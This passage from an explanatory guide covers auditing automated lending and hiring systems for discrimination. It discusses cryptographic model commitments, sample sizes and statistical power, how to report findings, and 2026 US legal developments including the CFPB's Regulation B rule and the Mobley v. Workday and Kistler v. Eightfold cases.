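1. The operator commits to a model and proves that its gap is below the limit on a set of test data.
2. Each customer receives a signed decision and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the application and the result. The auditor cannot read either from the fingerprint.
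3. The operator proves that the gap among real customers is also below the limit, and that a random sample of their decisions came from the sealed model.

Checking a sample is enough because it would almost certainly reveal widespread substitution. If 1% of decisions came from another model, a sample of 500 decisions would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), however many customers there were. The sample could still miss substitution that affected only a few decisions.

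The customer's part takes 0.23 seconds. An earlier system needed about four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters. The later audit takes an average of 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters and does not require customers to be present.

The operator has to cooperate throughout, and enough customers have to send their fingerprints. Franzese and colleagues also assume that customers describe themselves truthfully and that the operator, auditor and customers do not collude. A certificate is reliable for new cases only if the operator commits to its model before anyone draws fresh, independent audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable on this point. Even a sound proof covers only the chosen measure, which may be based on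 the wrong outcome.

### Letting the operator update its model

Operators often have good reasons to change a model, such as a shift in the economy, and a full audit can take months. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the operator declare in advance which models it might switch to. The auditor measures the current model's gap on a random sample of its decisions, then looks for declared models whose gap is within a margin *ε* of this one. The operator may switch to any of these without invalidating the audit's finding about the gap.

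If the list of possible models is finite, the number of sampled decisions that guarantees she can find a suitable model is roughly

(18 / *ε*²) × ln(8 × number of possible models / *δ*)

where *δ* is the acceptable chance of error. For 1,000 possible models, a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of error, this is about 86,000 decisions. Allowing 10,000 models adds only about a fifth to that number, but halving the margin quadruples it.

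The formula gives the sample size needed in the worst case, and smaller samples may be enough. The researchers started from a logistic regression model and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on records of student performance. An error of 2.3 points is still large if the legal limit is 5. If the declared class has unlimited flexibility, no sample is large enough.

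This approach relies on a truthful declaration and a genuine sample, so it works best alongside a defence that checks the answers. It also preserves only the measure the auditor chose, so a new model with the same gap might still refuse different people.

### Choosing a defence

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor can require of the operator. A regulator may be able to impose a procedure by law, and a contracted auditor can insist on one before she signs. A journalist usually has to work without the operator's help.

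| Defence | Regulator | Journalist | Contracted auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Good routine check on an official interface | Usually the best choice, if users' decisions are visible or users will share them | Useful if she can collect users' decisions independently |
| Concealed queries | Strong choice if she can impose the procedure and has enough check cases | Rarely possible | Good choice if the contract requires it |
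| Pooled answers | Suitable when vetted institutions hold the relevant cases | Possible with trusted partners, if they can all query the system | Suitable when several clients use the same system |
| Cryptographic proof | Strongest evidence about which model is in use, if customers take part | Only if the operator publishes proofs that outsiders can check | Good choice when the operator will not reveal its model |
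| Approved updates | Useful as a condition of permission to operate | Rarely possible | Good choice for a client that updates often, alongside a check on its answers |

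## Reporting a finding, and how courts and regulators use it

A judge, regulator or journalist can rarely repeat an audit, because the data are usually secret, so they have to rely on the auditor's written report. The table shows what the report should state, using two audits of the hypothetical lender as examples, the paired test on postcodes and the comparison of approval rates between groups.

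| | Paired test | Decision records |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Change in approval rate when a southern postcode replaces a northern one | Gap in approval rates between groups *a* and *b* |
| Unit of analysis | Pairs of applications to one version of the model | Applicants for one type of loan |
| Access | Queries | Records of 2,000 decisions, with each applicant's group |
| Main assumptions | Nothing else differed within a pair, and the lender answered as it answers real applicants | The records are complete and the group labels are correct |
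| Result (95% interval) | 1.3 points (0.4 to 2.2) | 21 points (17 to 25) |
| Number of tests run | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest effect it would probably detect | 1.3 points | 6 points |

The two results do not conflict, because postcode is only one of the differences between the groups. A reader who saw only the figures "1.3 points" and "21 points" could easily think otherwise.

An auditor should report how many tests she ran, because a reader who sees only the significant results cannot correct for the others. The 95% interval accounts only for chance, so when outcomes or group membership are missing, she should also report bounds on the estimate and state how badly her main assumption would have to fail before the finding no longer held.

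### When "no disparity found" means very little

Suppose an auditor obtains only 50 decisions from each group, and the lender approved 35 people from group *a* (70%) and 30 from group *b* (60%). The *z*-test gives about 1.05, well short of 1.96, so she reports that she found no significant disparity. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −9 to 29 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight preference for group *b* to a much lower approval rate for that group.

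She could have worked out beforehand that her sample was too small. The smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

where *p* is the overall approval rate and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Here the result is 2.8 × √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.04), or 27 points.

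If the true gap were 10 points, this audit would miss it about 82% of the time. Someone who had thought a 10-point gap and no gap equally likely should now raise the chance of no gap only from 50% to about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.82)).

A null result is informative when every gap in its interval is too small to worry about. Vohra and Ravikiran's test of names in hiring decisions came close, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.2 points. An operator that pays for its own audit has reason to prefer a small sample, so a regulator should set the largest acceptable gap and the minimum sample size before the audit begins.

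### Which finding answers which legal question

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where someone is treated differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. An audit can support one of these claims without providing evidence for or against the other.

| Legal question | Most relevant finding | What it leaves open |
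|---|---|---|
| Did the system treat like cases differently? | Paired test | Whether the changed cue stands for the protected trait, and whether the operator intended the difference |
| Did a neutral practice affect one group more? | Gap in selection rates | Whether the operator can justify the practice |
| Does the practice serve its stated purpose? | Error rates, and a check that the model predicts the right outcome | How refused people would have turned out |
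| Would a less harmful practice have served as well? | Comparison with an alternative system | What the change would cost |

If the hypothetical lender passes a paired test on group membership, it has a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment. The 21-point gap could still support a claim of disparate impact, but it would not settle that claim, because the lender can still argue that its criteria predict repayment.

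In a 2026 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, a magistrate judge noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value" on disparate impact, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The law firm also warns employers that if they fail to keep data on adverse impact, an enforcement agency may infer adverse impact from the missing data. Federal agencies base that inference on the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC has voted to rescind.

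### The 2026 change in US credit law

Lenders now face fewer claims based on selection rates. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The rule took effect on 21 July and eliminated the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's case against the car lender Ally relied on imputed race and a claim of disparate impact, so the bureau could not bring the same case under its new reading of the act.

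The bureau argues mainly from the text of the statute. According to Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, it concluded that the act's wording does not authorise liability for disparate impact, and that earlier interpretations had relied solely on legislative history. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the change and criticises the old approach for using broad theories without demonstrable causation. A gap in selection rates does not show which input caused it, but auditors can investigate that with paired tests if lenders let them query the model. The old rule also allowed lenders to defend practices that had a legitimate business justification.

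Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule. They argue that disparate-impact liability is still needed because lending discrimination persists and AI products sometimes disguise it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

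They also object to narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer explains that the ban had stopped lenders from choosing to avoid Black communities when they placed branches or marketed loans. Application records cannot show this exclusion, because the people affected never apply.

The Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose disparate-impact liability, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. A 21-point gap in mortgage approvals could still support a federal claim. For a car loan, the auditor would need a state law that covers it, or evidence of disparate treatment, such as emails showing that the lender chose postcode as a stand-in for race.

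The state laws face challenges too. In September the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that adjusts scores until the groups match does run that risk, but lenders can sometimes reduce a gap without considering race. Suppose the hypothetical lender trained its model to predict full repayment instead of late payments, and again approved 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones. It would approve 78.8% of group *a* and 69.0% of group *b*. The approval gap would fall from 21 points to about 10, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.88.

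### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

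The case against Workday will help decide whether a vendor is liable for the effects of software that employers operate. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

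Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. It argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, since Congress had considered an amendment to allow such suits and did not pass it. Lin disagreed in March 2026 (HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*), and in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June she also let claims under California law go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, even if its customers were not liable.

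The plaintiffs have had less success obtaining evidence. On 29 May the magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own that data under their contracts with Workday. She also ruled that attorney–client privilege protected Workday's internal bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. CDF Labor Law notes that employers may still have to hand over their own data under subpoena. The privilege ruling gives other vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, which would keep the results from outside auditors.

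The missing data now help Workday's defence. In filings of 10 November 2026, Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data obtained in the case do not include it. It also argued that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny).

That comparison is weak evidence that the software has no effect. The plaintiffs cite more than 27 million job offers from 356 million applications made through Workday in 2024, or about 7.6%. At that rate, if the software had no effect, someone who applied to one employer with the feature and one without would get no offer from either about 85% of the time. If the software halved her chance at the first employer, the figure would be 89%. A better test would compare the gap in selection rates between older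 and younger applicants at the 112 employers with the gap at the others, but this requires the applicants' ages and outcomes.

The court in the Workday case will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can sue as a class and whether more than 15,000 people can continue their age claims together. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Deciding who belongs could therefore force the disclosure of records showing which applicants the software assessed. If the court breaks up the group, the claims would become individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few applicants acting alone could afford to collect enough records to measure a disparity.

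### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold under a 1970 law that governs reports about consumers and two California laws, so they do not have to prove a disparity (*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026)). They argue that the "Match Score" Eightfold's software gives job candidates is a consumer report (ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026)). The complaint alleges that the company collected data such as social media profiles, location and online activity, and labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)).

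The plaintiffs filed in a California state court in January, and the case later moved to federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. The company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The dispute is partly about where the data come from, because software looks more like an internal tool if it only ranks the CVs an employer has received than if it gathers information about candidates elsewhere.

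If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to tell applicants about such reports, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of its contents. Applicants could then dispute errors. They would learn that a decision had been made and see some of the information behind it, but not how the software scored anyone else. Auditors would have to pool many people's records to compare groups, as they must under Europe's right of access.

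### New York City's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit at least once a year and publish a summary. The summary must include the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios by sex and race, so readers can compare groups and calculate some of the missing confidence intervals. The law does not ban tools with poor audit results, but other discrimination laws still apply.

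Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could exceed $500,000 over a year. But the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

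Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law, because even an applicant who looks for an audit and finds none cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that its tool influences decisions too little for the law to apply. A public register of the tools in use, with random inspections, would remove much of this uncertainty. The city's experience is therefore better evidence about weak enforcement than about whether published audits reduce discrimination.

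### How the tax authority responded

The IRS changed its practice without a court order. In May 2023, about four months after Elzayn and colleagues released their findings on race and tax audits, Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits.

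Reducing the number of audits would spare many Black taxpayers from being audited, but would not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved audits of people claiming the credit and selected them as it did in 2014, the gap in audit rates would halve, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited. To reduce that ratio, the IRS would have to change how it selects returns.
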